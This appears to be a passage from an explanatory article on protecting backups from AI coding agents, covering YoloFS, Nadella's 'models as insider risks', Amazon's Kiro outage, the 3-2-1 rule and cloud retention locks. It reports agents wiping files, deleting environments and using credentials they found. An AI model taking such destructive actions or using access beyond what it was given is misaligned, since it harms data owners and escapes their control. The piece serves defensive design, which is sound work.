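Zhong and colleagues also built a file system called YoloFS, after "YOLO mode", users' name for letting an agent run without asking permission. YoloFS holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent which files each command has altered. The researchers tested it on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as running a code formatter, also destroyed files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8.

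In the other three cases, Claude saw the changes but thought they were part of the job. In one, a script copied a project's source code to another folder and deleted the original. The user could still have rejected the changes in all three cases, because YoloFS doesn't let an agent make its own changes final. That control is outside the agent, and it was the one that worked in all 11 cases. It doesn't replace a backup, though, because the originals and the held changes are on the same disk.

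### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is an old precaution that divides a job so that no one person can complete the dangerous part alone. In an accounts department, for example, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) pairs it with least privilege, which means giving people only the access their work requires, and lists the pair second among its practices, after staff training. Carnegie Mellon's later *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* still includes the pair, along with a practice on secure backup and recovery.

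DShield, a site where security staff exchange advice, suggests having a backup group that shares no duties with system administrators or developers. The equivalent for an agent is an identity that can change production but can't delete the backups.

This separation is easy to undo without noticing. In a small firm, the developer who runs the servers often looks after the backups too, so an agent running under that developer's login has access to both. The same happens in a larger firm if the production and backup teams give their credentials to the same agent.

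The separation matters more for agents than for employees, partly because agents act so fast. In the Claude Code case of September 2026, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, if the developer's count is right. The count comes from a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for a colleague to notice and intervene.

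Agents also have no job to lose. Employers deter human insiders with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, and try to spot trouble through managers and personnel departments. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that traditional insider threats depend on human motivation and limited attention, while a misdirected agent can keep working under valid credentials for long periods. Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risks from agents and insiders "functionally indistinguishable", because although the possible damage may be the same, several of the usual ways of preventing it have no effect on an agent.

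Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose any reviewer misses one harmful deletion in ten. Two people who make unrelated mistakes would both miss only one in a hundred. But if a misleading folder name causes one copy of a model to make a mistake, it will probably cause a second copy to make the same one, so a firm that has one agent propose a deletion and another approve it may still miss nearly one in ten. A human reviewer helps only if they check the agent's actions, and Zhong and colleagues found 80 reports in which users had let those actions through automatically, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts.

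Agents readily use credentials they come across, as one did at PocketOS. An employee who finds a colleague's password in a file may also use it, but most employees know they shouldn't. A policy that separates duties is therefore not enough for an agent. The backup administrator's credential also has to be stored where the agent can't read it.

An agent's permissions are easier to limit than an employee's. A program can grant an agent new permissions for each task and withdraw them an hour later, which would be hard to do with an employee and might cause resentment.

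### Nadella's insiders and Amazon's misconfigured role

Microsoft's chief executive brought the idea of treating models as insiders to a wide audience in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), an essay posted on X on 10 October. Nadella argued that companies should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start. He reasoned that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and he did not claim that models are necessarily malicious. Also, no one can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, the numbers that determine its output.

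For backups, the most important part of Nadella's argument is that the controls on a model must sit outside it. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He also wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, and no model checking its own work. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Sydney in November that models need "very capable layers" around them, with a separate identity, permissions and audit trail for each. Microsoft sells security and identity software, so it stands to gain if companies take this advice, though they can follow it without buying from Microsoft.

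Nadella's argument leads to the same test for backups as ransomware did, though his essay doesn't say so. Its seven principles include an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task, but a person can't use it within nine seconds. None of the principles covers restoring what the model has destroyed.

Other published designs are also much better at showing an owner what happened than at getting the data back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only two clearly showed a means of recovery. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have recovery systems they don't describe.

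Amazon has argued instead that an agent is ordinary automation and that the fault lies with whoever gave it too much access. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

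Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production, but it didn't say whether Kiro had deleted the environment.

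According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a digest of press coverage, Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. If that is right, those permissions let Kiro bypass Amazon's separation of duties.

The argument continued in March, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved AI tools and that AI hadn't caused it. But Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that an internal Amazon document written for a meeting originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting.

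Amazon's view has considerable merit. A badly written script with the same role could have done the same damage, and narrower permissions would have stopped both. Some agents need very little power. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's servers. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put checks on the rest. One wrong deletion among the remaining 3.1% could do serious damage, so the checks matter more than the high share of reads.

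The natural fix for ordinary automation is to remove its permission to delete backups and then back up as before. An owner who treats an agent as an insider should also assume that the permissions will sometimes be wrong, and keep a copthat survives when they are. Amazon attributes the December outage to a role that allowed more than it should have, which supports the second approach. Amazon is one of the world's most experienced cloud companies. Smaller firms will make the same mistake, and a backup that is safe only while every role is correct won't survive it.

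## The 3-2-1 rule and what ransomware added to it

The 3-2-1 rule, the best-known advice on backups, is to keep three copies of anything important, on two different kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. The original normally counts as one of the three, so the owner has to make two backups. The rule doesn't cover roles or permissions.

The photographer Peter Krogh arrived at the 3-2-1 rule by questioning IT professionals, according to Seagate's *Data Storage 101*. He published it in *The DAM Book*, a guide to managing digital photographs. Barracuda's *3-2-1 Backup Rule* dates the book to 2005, while other writers cite the 2009 edition. The rule reached US government guidance in *Data Backup Options* (2012), which Carnegie Mellon University produced for US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *3-2-1 Backup Rule* (2018) still introduced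 it to record keepers as a "newish concept". CISA now recommends it to businesses as a trusted guideline.

### What each number is for

Two copies are enough to survive one failed disk. The third protects the data after the failure, when only one copy would otherwise be left and somebody in a hurry might overwrite it.

Using two kinds of storage protects against a fault shared by every unit of one kind. Suppose a firm buys ten identical drives with a firmware bug that makes them fail after a certain number of hours. All ten could fail in the same week, but a copy on tape would still be readable. The off-site copy protects against fire, flood and theft, which can take everything in a building.

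South Korea's government lost 858 terabytes of work data because it lacked that last copy. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at the National Information Resources Service's data centre in Daejeon affected 647 systems and destroyed 96 of them, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. One of the 96 was G-Drive, an online store where the government had advised its employees since 2018 to save all their work documents rather than keep them on their own computers. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that officials considered G-Drive's data irrecoverable because nobody had backed it up.

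Accounts differ on how many people lost files. The interior ministry's figure is the safest to use. It put the number of employees with space on the drive that August at nearly 191,000, according to a news report reposted as *South Korea* (2025). Government Technology gives 125,000. *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) gives some 750,000, which may be everyone entitled to use the drive.

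It is also unclear how well the government had protected the other 95 systems. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* says all of them had backups. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 had server disaster recovery, and it questions an official claim that more than 60% of systems had daily backups. A system can have a backup without server disaster recovery, which usually means a second set of machines ready to take over, but it still seems doubtful that all 95 had backups.

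The government reportedly didn't back up G-Drive because it was too large. That isn't very convincing, since 858 terabytes shared among 191,000 people is about 4.5 gigabytes each, less than a cheap memory stick holds. Almost any copy in another city would have saved the files, even one with poor access controls, because the fire could only destroy equipment at the site.

### Three copies under one login

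Suppose a hotel chain keeps its live bookings in a cloud database, exports them every night to the same provider's file storage, and copies each export to a region on another continent. This satisfies 3-2-1, but the chain's administrator can delete all three copies, and so can an agent running with the administrator's credentials. The intruder at Code Spaces destroyed the company's offsite backups along with the rest.

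Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. The inputs here are illustrative, because nobody has reliable figures for how often agents destroy data.

Say each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and that the three losses have nothing to do with one another. The chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. (Even that is pessimistic, because it assumes that nobody replaces a lost copy during the year.)

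Now add an event that destroys all three copies together, such as an agent misusing the administrator's login, and give it a 0.5% chance each year. If *p* is the chance of losing one copy by itself and *s* is the chance of the shared event, the chance of total loss is:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*³ = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.5%

The risk is now about 5,000 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared event. A fourth copy under the same login reduces the chance of losing every copy to unrelated failures from one in a million to one in a hundred million, but the total risk only falls from 0.5001% to 0.5000%. Buying more reliable disks would make just as little difference.

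The 3-2-1 rule protects against ransomware and accidental deletion only if at least one copy is beyond the reach of the login that causes the damage, and the rule doesn't require that. Rick Vanover of Veeam, a company that sells backup software, therefore overstates the rule's protection when he writes in *Guest perspective from Rick Vanover of Veeam* that it can address nearly any kind of failure, including those two. He also goes further than the rule by advising readers to keep at least one copy offline or air-gapped, with no working connection to the systems it protects.

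### The extra one and the zero

Veeam has since built that advice into a longer rule, 3-2-1-1-0, which its *What is the 3-2-1 Backup Rule?* presents as the company's own update for modern threats. The additional 1 is a copy that is offline, air-gapped or immutable. The 0 stands for zero errors when the owner tests restoring the backups. In its technical guidance, Veeam adds that ideally every copy should be immutable.

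Veeam sells a product that runs those tests, so it has a commercial interest in recommending the zero. But people who investigate attacks give similar advice. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of casework by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It recommends immutable storage and separating backups from the directory that manages a company's logins.

The same arithmetic shows what the extra 1 is worth. Keep the three copies and the 0.5% shared event, but move one copy so that the event reaches it only 2% of the time. The figure isn't zero because passwords leak and administrators misconfigure things. When the event happens, it still destroys the other two copies. The protected copy fails to save the data if the event reaches it (2%), or if it survives the event but has been lost for some unrelated reason (1% of the remaining 98%):

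0.005 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.015%

The chance of total loss is about 34 times lower than before, though the chain has no more copies than it started with.

A third of the remaining risk comes from the protected copy's 1% chance of being unusable, and 1% is only reasonable for a tested backup. If an untested copy has a 20% chance of failing when the owner needs it, the chance of total loss rises to about 0.11%, seven times higher. Published estimates of failure rates are poor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a figure of 58% for backups that fail during recovery, from the IT company Invenio IT. That seems too high as a general rate, given how many ransomware victims restore their data from backups.

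Tampering by attackers is another reason to test backups. According to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Trends*, intruders in 2025 repeatedly changed backup schedules and settings as well as deleting backups, and the victim might not discover the changes until trying to restore. An agent that edits a backup schedule by mistake could leave the same hidden gap in the backups.

Some backup products have no setting that makes a copy immutable. *3-2-1-1-0 Backup Strategy*, a hosting company's guide to Proxmox Backup Server, says this is true of that program and advises giving the offsite server completely independent logins instead, with no directory, tokens or administrator passwords shared with production. For anyone using that program, the extra 1 depends on who can log in, and a shared password would remove that protection even if the number of copies stayed the same.

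### How often attackers reach the backups

Figures on this come mostly from surveys, and most of their sponsors sell backup products, including Veeam, Rubrik and Object First. Veeam surveyed organisations in the Americas, Europe and Australia for *From Risk to Resilience* (2025). Rubrik (2025) and Object First (2026) commissioned their surveys from outside research firms. Sophos, which mainly sells security software and monitoring, sponsored the largest of the 2026 surveys, *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026).

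| Survey | Who answered | Attacks on backups | Payment and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam, 2025 | 1,300 organisations, of which 900 had suffered an attack in the past year | 89% had backup storage targeted; on average, attackers altered or deleted 34% of it | 64% paid |
| Rubrik, 2025 | Over 1,600 IT and security leaders in 10 countries, surveyed with Wakefield | 74% reported partial compromise, 35% complete | 86% paid |
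| Sophos, 2026 | 2,158 victims with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries, interviewed by Vanson Bourne from January to March | No figure | Of those with encrypted data, 48% paid and 66% used backups; 55% of all victims recovered within a week |
| Object First, 2026 | 700 people at organisations with 1,000 to 9,999 employees, surveyed by Omdia in February and March | No figure | 39% recovered at least three-quarters of their data |

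Rubrik's two figures for compromised backups add up to 109%, so some respondents must appear in both, and the 74% is hard to interpret. Veeam's figures are clearer and suggest that attackers nearly always try to reach the backups and often destroy only some of them.

Investigators report the same behaviour. Kutscher writes that ransomware groups in 2025 systematically targeted backup infrastructure and deleted backups from cloud storage. His article, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, doesn't give a rate, but it describes what investigators found rather than what managers recalled in a survey. FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report* retells one of the Mandiant cases, in which attackers took passwords for storage and cloud accounts from the servers that managed the backups, then used them to delete millions of backup objects. However many copies the victim had, those passwords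 gave access to a great many of them.

The best source for comparing victims who lost their backups with victims who kept them is still a Sophos survey of 2,974 victims, which Vanson Bourne conducted in early 2024. None of the 2025 and 2026 surveys in the table includes this comparison. Adam, in *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes*, reports that attackers tried to compromise the backups of 94% of victims and that 57% of the attempts succeeded, so about 54% of all victims had their backups compromised.

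Of the victims whose backups were compromised, 67% paid the ransom, compared with 36% of the other victims, and only 26% recovered fully within a week, compared with 46%. Their median recovery cost was $3 million, eight times that of the other victims.

Losing the backups probably accounts for only part of the difference. Attackers also encrypted data at 85% of the organisations with compromised backups, against 52% of the rest, and a compromised backup doesn't make production data easier to encrypt. As Adam acknowledges, the organisations with compromised backups may have had weaker defences overall.

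Research with no backup company involved has found a similar pattern. The University of Twente's *UT PhD offers new insights* describes a study by doctoral researcher Meurs, working with the Dutch police, which found that organisations with recoverable backups were 27 times less likely to pay. This is also a correlation, but its direction is unsurprising.

The overall payment rates are less reliable. They range from 48% to 86% in the table and even more widely elsewhere. The rate fell from 77% to 20% over six years among cases handled by Coveware, an incident-response firm that Veeam owns. Meurs told Computer Weekly that only about five in 100 organisations had working backup recovery and that the other 95 paid. But Coveware's clients had hired specialists to help them avoid paying, while many of the victims Meurs studied presumably had few options left. Comparisons within one survey are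 more useful than any single percentage.

The survey results also seem to conflict on whether recovery is improving. Sophos reports that the share of victims with encrypted data who restored it from backups rose from 54% to 66% in a year, while Object First reports that the share recovering at least three-quarters of their data fell from 57% in 2024 to 39%. Both could be right, because restoring from a backup doesn't always recover everything. In another Veeam survey, covered in ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery*, organisations recovered 72% of the affected data on average, and only 28% of them recovered all of it.

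Few organisations appear to have the extra 1. Only 16% of respondents to Object First's survey said that their backup storage was proof against even the most privileged administrator. That figure warrants caution because Object First sells storage that it describes in exactly those terms. Veeam, which did not apply such a strict definition, found that 32% used immutable storage.

The 94% rate of attempts doesn't apply to agents, because ransomware crews look for backups on purpose and a mistaken agent usually doesn't. The 57% success rate is more relevant because it suggests that in over half of these organisations, someone with enough access to production could also damage the backups, and an agent starts with that access.

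The surveys leave out the smallest firms. Sophos interviewed only people at companies with at least 100 employees, and Object First's minimum was 1,000. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes that many small and medium-sized firms back up at least nightly but often leave the backups connected to the network or the cloud, and that few have immutable backups. This assumption is a judgement made for a risk model rather than a measurement, but it fits the incidents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club.

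### Scoring a small cloud setup

A hypothetical company has one production database on Amazon RDS. It keeps seven days of automated backups in the same region and exports the database every night to a storage bucket in a second region, which is more than many small companies do. The company keeps everything in one AWS account, has never tried restoring a backup, and has a developer's agent working with the account's administrator role.

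| Digit | If a disk fails | If the agent deletes whatever its role allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | Pass: the automated backups and the export both survive | Fail: the role can delete the database, the automated backups and the export |
| 2 kinds of storage | Mostly a pass: the database and the bucket are separate services, though the company can't check what hardware they share | Fail: both services accept the same role |
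| 1 elsewhere | Pass, though a single failed disk doesn't require it | Fail: the agent can delete the bucket in the second region from where it is |
| 1 offline or immutable | Missing, but the company can recover without it | Fail: there is no such copy |
| 0 errors | Unknown: the company will find out during the restoration | Unknown, and irrelevant if no copy is left |

The company would probably recover from a failed disk within a few hours. Against the agent, its backups meet none of the rule's four requirements for copies, so it would have to rely on Amazon's support staff finding data to restore, as Grigorev did.

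Sending the existing export to an account the agent can't log in to would change the right-hand column, unlike adding another region or a second nightly export. A retention lock that kept anyone from deleting the export for a month would add further protection. A tape would also work. Rackspace's *3-2-1 backup rule for the cloud* notes that if a company's data is already in the cloud, the offsite copy could be a tape in its own office. Whichever it chooses, the company should restore the copy once to check that it works, which takes an afternoon for a small database.

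## How write-once storage and retention locks work

The small company that kept everything in one AWS account could leave its nightly export there and still protect it from an agent with the administrator role if the storage service rejected requests to delete the export. Engineers call this write-once storage, or WORM, for "write once, read many".

In the first WORM storage, the optical discs that companies bought in the 1980s, a laser made permanent physical marks in the recording layer. A drive could read the marks repeatedly, but no command could restore the layer to its earlier state.

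American brokers have to keep many of their records for years, and a broker under investigation may have a motive to destroy some of them. Rule 17a-4(f), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1997, required brokers who kept these records electronically to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2003 the SEC accepted ordinary rewritable disks, as long as controls built into the storage system blocked changes until the retention period ended. Since 2023 brokers have also been able to use systems that allow changes but log every one.

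The software locks that cloud companies sell still follow that rule closely. Microsoft hired Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, to check its locks against the SEC's requirements, and Cohasset has also assessed Amazon's. The rule suits the problem of privileged agents because it was always a defence against insiders who run a storage system and may want to destroy what is on it.

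### Deleting and overwriting a locked backup

Amazon's lock for its S3 storage service is Object Lock. It works only in buckets with versioning, a setting that makes S3 keep the old version of a file when somebody replaces it. The lock applies to a single version, as AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains. When a program uploads a backup, S3 does the following:

1. It stores the upload as a new version with its own ID.
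2. It sets a retain-until date. If the upload doesn't specify one, S3 adds the bucket's default period, such as 30 days, to the time of creation.
3. It saves that date with the version.
4. It checks the date whenever somebody asks to delete that version.

An ordinary delete request gives the file's name but no version ID. S3 returns a success response and adds a delete marker, an empty entry that hides the file. The backup disappears from the normal listing, but the locked version is still there. Anyone with the right permission can make it visible again by removing the marker, because the lock doesn't cover markers, according to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*.

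The backup will therefore look deleted to an agent that sends this request, and it may look deleted to the owner too. PocketOS's backups also disappeared from view while a copy survived, but PocketOS needed Railway's staff to find that copy. An S3 customer can list the hidden versions without help.

If a delete request includes a version ID, S3 tries to delete that version permanently. If the version is locked, S3 keeps it and returns an "Access Denied" error until the retain-until date.

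S3 also keeps the earlier version when a program uploads a file under the same name, and it adds the upload as a new version with its own date. A good backup therefore survives if an agent overwrites it with an empty file, but a restoration script that fetches the latest version will get the empty file.

Once somebody turns on Object Lock for a bucket, nobody can turn it off or suspend versioning there. However, AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* warns that an upload with its own lock settings overrides the bucket's default retention period, so an agent that writes backups could lock them for one day instead of 30. A policy that rejects uploads with the wrong settings can prevent this, preferably one set for the whole organisation, which an administrator of the account can't override.

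### Governance mode and compliance mode

Each S3 lock has one of two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission, BypassGovernanceRetention, can shorten the lock or delete the version. In compliance mode, no user can do either, not even the root user, the account's most powerful login. Nobody can change a compliance lock to governance mode. In both modes, anyone with the ordinary permission to set locks can extend a lock.

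Suppose the hotel chain uploads a backup of its bookings at 02:00 on 1 March with a 30-day lock, which ends at 02:00 on 31 March. An agent with full administrator rights tries to get rid of it on 10 March and again on 2 April.

| What the agent tries | 10 March, governance mode | 10 March, compliance mode | 2 April, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delete | S3 hides the backup but keeps it | S3 hides the backup but keeps it | S3 hides the backup but keeps it |
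| Delete of the named version | Works if the request includes the bypass option | Fails | Works |
| Upload under the same name | S3 keeps the backup as an older version | S3 keeps the backup as an older version | S3 keeps the backup as an older version |
| Shorten or remove the lock | Works if the request includes the bypass option | Fails | Unnecessary, since the lock has ended |
| Lengthen the lock | Works | Works | Works, as a new lock |
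| Read or copy the backup | Works | Works | Works |

An agent with permission to bypass governance mode can delete a locked version by adding one option to the command. This permission is easy to grant by accident, because a policy that allows every action includes it. In a demonstration by the training company KodeKloud, an ordinary user failed to delete a locked version, but an administrator with such a policy succeeded. AWS's website adds the option automatically for users who have the permission, so an agent working through a browser might never learn that there was a lock. Governance mode is useful against an agent only if the agent's role lacks the permission and the agent can't obtain it elsewhere.

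On 10 March, compliance mode protects the backup whatever the agent's role, but by 2 April neither mode does. The chain makes a backup every night, though, so at noon on 2 April the 30 newest, from 4 March onwards, are still locked. In compliance mode, the agent can therefore permanently delete only backups made before 4 March. The right lock length depends mostly on how quickly somebody would notice damage.

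### Legal holds and event holds

A legal hold is a lock without an end date. Lawyers use it when they may need certain files for a court case or investigation but don't know for how long. It blocks deletion just as a retention period does, and the permission to bypass governance mode doesn't override it.

Anyone with permission to set legal holds can also remove them, and a full administrator has that permission. An agent with full administrator access can therefore remove a hold and, if the backup has no other lock, delete the backup. A legal hold is much more useful when a separate team controls it. AWS suggests letting lawyers manage the holds while the IT team keeps its usual storage permissions.

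Amazon added event holds to S3 Object Lock on 8 September 2026 (AWS, *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). An event hold also has no fixed end, but it comes with a retention period that starts only when somebody releases the hold. Its main purpose is record-keeping. For example, a firm that must keep contracts for five years after they end doesn't know at signing when those five years will finish.

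The same feature can protect backups. If the hotel chain puts a 30-day event hold on the 1 March backup in compliance mode, an agent must release the hold before it can delete the backup. If it releases the hold on 10 March, S3 sets the retain-until date to 9 April, and nobody can move that date earlier. The backup is still protected on 2 April, when an ordinary 30-day lock would already have ended. If the agent never releases the hold, the backup stays protected indefinitely.

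Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives customers a similar second chance, but the chain can choose any delay from one day to 100 years. It can also have one identity release holds and another delete versions. AWS notes that this separation requires compliance mode, because in governance mode a user with the bypass permission can do both.

Event holds have two drawbacks. The chain pays for every held backup until somebody releases it, so a person or program has to release old ones routinely. The 30 days help only if somebody notices the release. S3 can send a notification for each release, but if the chain releases a backup every night, a release by a mistaken agent may look much like the others.

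### Locks on a whole vault

A cloud provider's backup service keeps a company's recovery points in a vault, so the company doesn't usually handle individual files. The vault's owner can lock it.

AWS Backup Vault Lock has the same two modes as Object Lock. The owner can set a minimum and a maximum retention period, and any new backup job with a retention period outside that range fails. This stops an agent from filling the vault with backups that expire the next day. But an agent that changes the backup plan's retention period to one outside the range may stop new backups, though the old ones stay safe.

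An AWS vault lock in compliance mode becomes permanent only after a cooling-off period of at least 72 hours. AWS blocks deletions from the start, but until the period ends, an administrator can remove the lock and then delete the backups.

A script can easily set the wrong lock mode because, according to AWS's *PutBackupVaultLockConfiguration*, the command has no setting named "mode". If the script gives a number of days for the cooling-off period, AWS creates a compliance lock. If it leaves the number out, the lock can be removed at any time.

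Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offer similar locks under other names. Once any of the locks below is final, no user can shorten retention. The locks differ in when they become final and in who can shorten retention before then.

| Service | Who can shorten retention before the lock is final | When the lock becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock, governance mode | Users with the bypass permission | Never |
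| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | Nobody | As soon as S3 applies it to a version |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, governance mode | Users who can remove the vault lock | Never |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, compliance mode | Users who can remove the vault lock | On a date the owner chooses, at least 72 hours ahead |
| Azure Backup immutable vault | Users who can turn immutability off | When somebody locks the setting |
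| Azure Blob Storage retention policy | Users who can edit the policy | When somebody locks the policy |
| Google Cloud Storage Bucket Lock | Users who can edit the bucket's policy | When somebody locks the policy |
| Google Cloud backup vault | Vault administrators, but only for future backups | On a date the owner chooses |

Google's backup vault is stricter than the others before its lock date. An administrator can lower the minimum retention period until then, but the change applies only to backups made afterwards, so an agent with administrator rights can't use it to delete backups already in the vault. After the lock date, not even the project's owner can lower the minimum, according to Google Cloud.

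Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself about unlocked policies in Blob Storage, its general storage service. Microsoft's overview says they protect against deletion, but *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* warns that they don't. The difference hardly matters for an agent that can edit the policy, because it could remove the policy before deleting the data. Microsoft recommends unlocked policies only for short tests, typically under 24 hours.

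Azure Backup lets an owner lock recovery points for only part of their retention period. In an example from Microsoft, a company keeps backups for 180 days but makes them immutable for only the first 30. After that, the company can delete backups early if it needs the space, but an agent with the same access can delete them too.

### Backup servers and databases

An organisation that keeps backups on its own premises can get much the same protection from a hardened repository. This is usually a Linux server that marks each backup file with an attribute that blocks changes and deletion. Only the server's root user can remove the attribute. The program that receives backups over the network runs without root rights, so an agent that controls the backup software can add files but can't delete old ones. The organisation also turns off remote login, because anyone with root access could remove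 the attribute early.

Some storage systems that companies install themselves copy Amazon's design. VAST Data's *S3 Object Locking Overview* describes the same governance mode and bypass permission. For backups that the program NetBackup stores in Google Cloud, Cohesity's *About object-level immutable storage support for Google Cloud Storage* describes a similar mode called "enterprise mode" that a cloud administrator can lift.

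Backup software often sets these locks itself. Veeam's *Backup Immutability* states that its agent program (a backup tool, not an AI agent) uses compliance mode for every file it uploads to S3. The software's own retention setting is separate from the lock. If somebody shortens that setting, old recovery points disappear from the program's list, but the locked data stays in storage until the lock ends. The owner can then restore it only through a separate Veeam product.

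Database companies have begun to offer locked backups too, and Snowflake, which hosts large databases for analysis, advertises them as protection against AI agents. Snowflake writes in *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) that no user, role or agent, including the account administrator, can alter or delete its write-once backups. This is the vendor's own description, but the design matches compliance mode. Azure's locked vaults cover several kinds of database, including PostgreSQL. Google's backup vaults accept its Cloud SQL databases, with an enforced minimum retention of up to ten years.

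### When the lock is the mistake

A compliance lock enforces a retention setting even if someone chose it by mistake. In *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a post on Amazon's help forum, AWS re:Post, a customer describes accidentally running a backup job with its retention set to "forever". The backup went into a compliance-locked vault with a six-day retention setting, which the customer wrongly expected to take precedence. Those who replied, including an Amazon employee, said the only way to remove the backup was to close the whole AWS account, which would delete every other backup in it.

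The six days were probably a minimum. If the owner had also set a maximum, AWS would have rejected the job. AWS now warns customers to check for backups with unlimited retention before the cooling-off period ends.

Similar mistakes happen on the other clouds. In *How can i delete a bucket with retention policy?*, Khanhnam273 had accidentally locked a Google bucket, apparently for 100 years, while trying out Terraform. The only options offered in the replies were to wait or to delete the entire project. In *Need to have help removing immutability lock*, marcj (2026) asked in February how to undo immutability on an Azure vault, having turned it on before correcting the retention policy. A Microsoft moderator replied that if the vault was locked, even Azure's support staff couldn't override it. The user later wrote that they had needed to contact support, but didn't say whether it helped.

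The locks themselves cost nothing extra on AWS or Azure, so the bill for a mistake is the price of storage. AWS charges $0.05 per gigabyte a month for backups of S3 data in its Northern Virginia region. If a company locks 100 terabytes there for ten years, it pays:

100,000 GB × $0.05 × 120 months = $600,000

The same data costs less in an ordinary S3 bucket. S3's standard storage costs $0.023 per gigabyte a month for the first 50 terabytes and $0.022 for the next 450, according to the price list that Toor gives. At 1,024 gigabytes to the terabyte, 100 terabytes cost $2,304 a month, or about $276,000 over ten years. The company can also reduce this bill after the mistake by moving the locked files to a cheaper storage class, which Object Lock allows. The cheapest class, Glacier Deep Archive, costs about $101 a month for 100 terabytes, or roughly $12,000 over ten years, plus a fee for the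 move. AWS Backup generally doesn't allow this for a locked vault, because it blocks changes to a backup's lifecycle.

These sums are for a single mistaken backup at constant prices. If the mistake is in a default setting, every night's backup adds to the bill until somebody notices.

An agent could easily lock backups for too long by mistake. In S3, permission to set a lock is enough to extend one by decades, so an agent that can't delete any backups could still leave its owner paying to store all of them. A bucket policy can cap the retention period, and AWS gives an example with a ten-day limit. The cap doesn't apply to event holds, whose retention date keeps moving, so the owner has to restrict those separately. For vaults, AWS re:Post's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods* describes retention limits that a company can impose on all its accounts at once.

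It also makes sense to test a new configuration first in governance mode or with a one-day compliance lock. When it is unclear how long someone may need a file, AWS recommends a legal hold rather than a long retention period, because the owner can lift the hold once the need ends.

### Personal data in a locked backup

A lock can also prevent deletions that the law requires. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. Suppose a guest asks the hotel chain on 10 March to erase their bookings, and the chain removes them from the live database that afternoon. The guest's details are still in the locked backups, and the chain can't delete the latest of these, made that morning, until 9 April.

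Organisations usually reconcile retention locks with erasure requests by keeping the lock short and letting the backups expire. The UK's data protection regulator accepts that erased data may stay in backups until the organisation's normal schedule replaces them, as long as nobody uses the data for anything else and the organisation is open with the person about the delay. A 30-day lock fits this approach fairly well. A ten-year lock on a customer database would be very hard to defend unless a law required the organisation to keep the records. The GDPR exempts data that an organisation must keep under EU or national law, but American rules such as the SEC's don't qualify. Setting a maximum retention period on the vault also helps, since it stops anyone from creating a backup that outlasts the organisation's policy.

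The chain must also make sure that restoring a backup doesn't bring back the guest's erased data. If it restores the 1 March backup on 20 March, the erased bookings return to the live database. Organisations therefore keep a short list of erasures, usually customer numbers and dates, and repeat those erasures after every restoration. They have to store the list outside the database, or the restoration will revert it to an earlier version too.

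A more technical answer is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key before backing it up. To erase someone's data, the organisation destroys that person's key, which makes the locked copy unreadable without deleting it.

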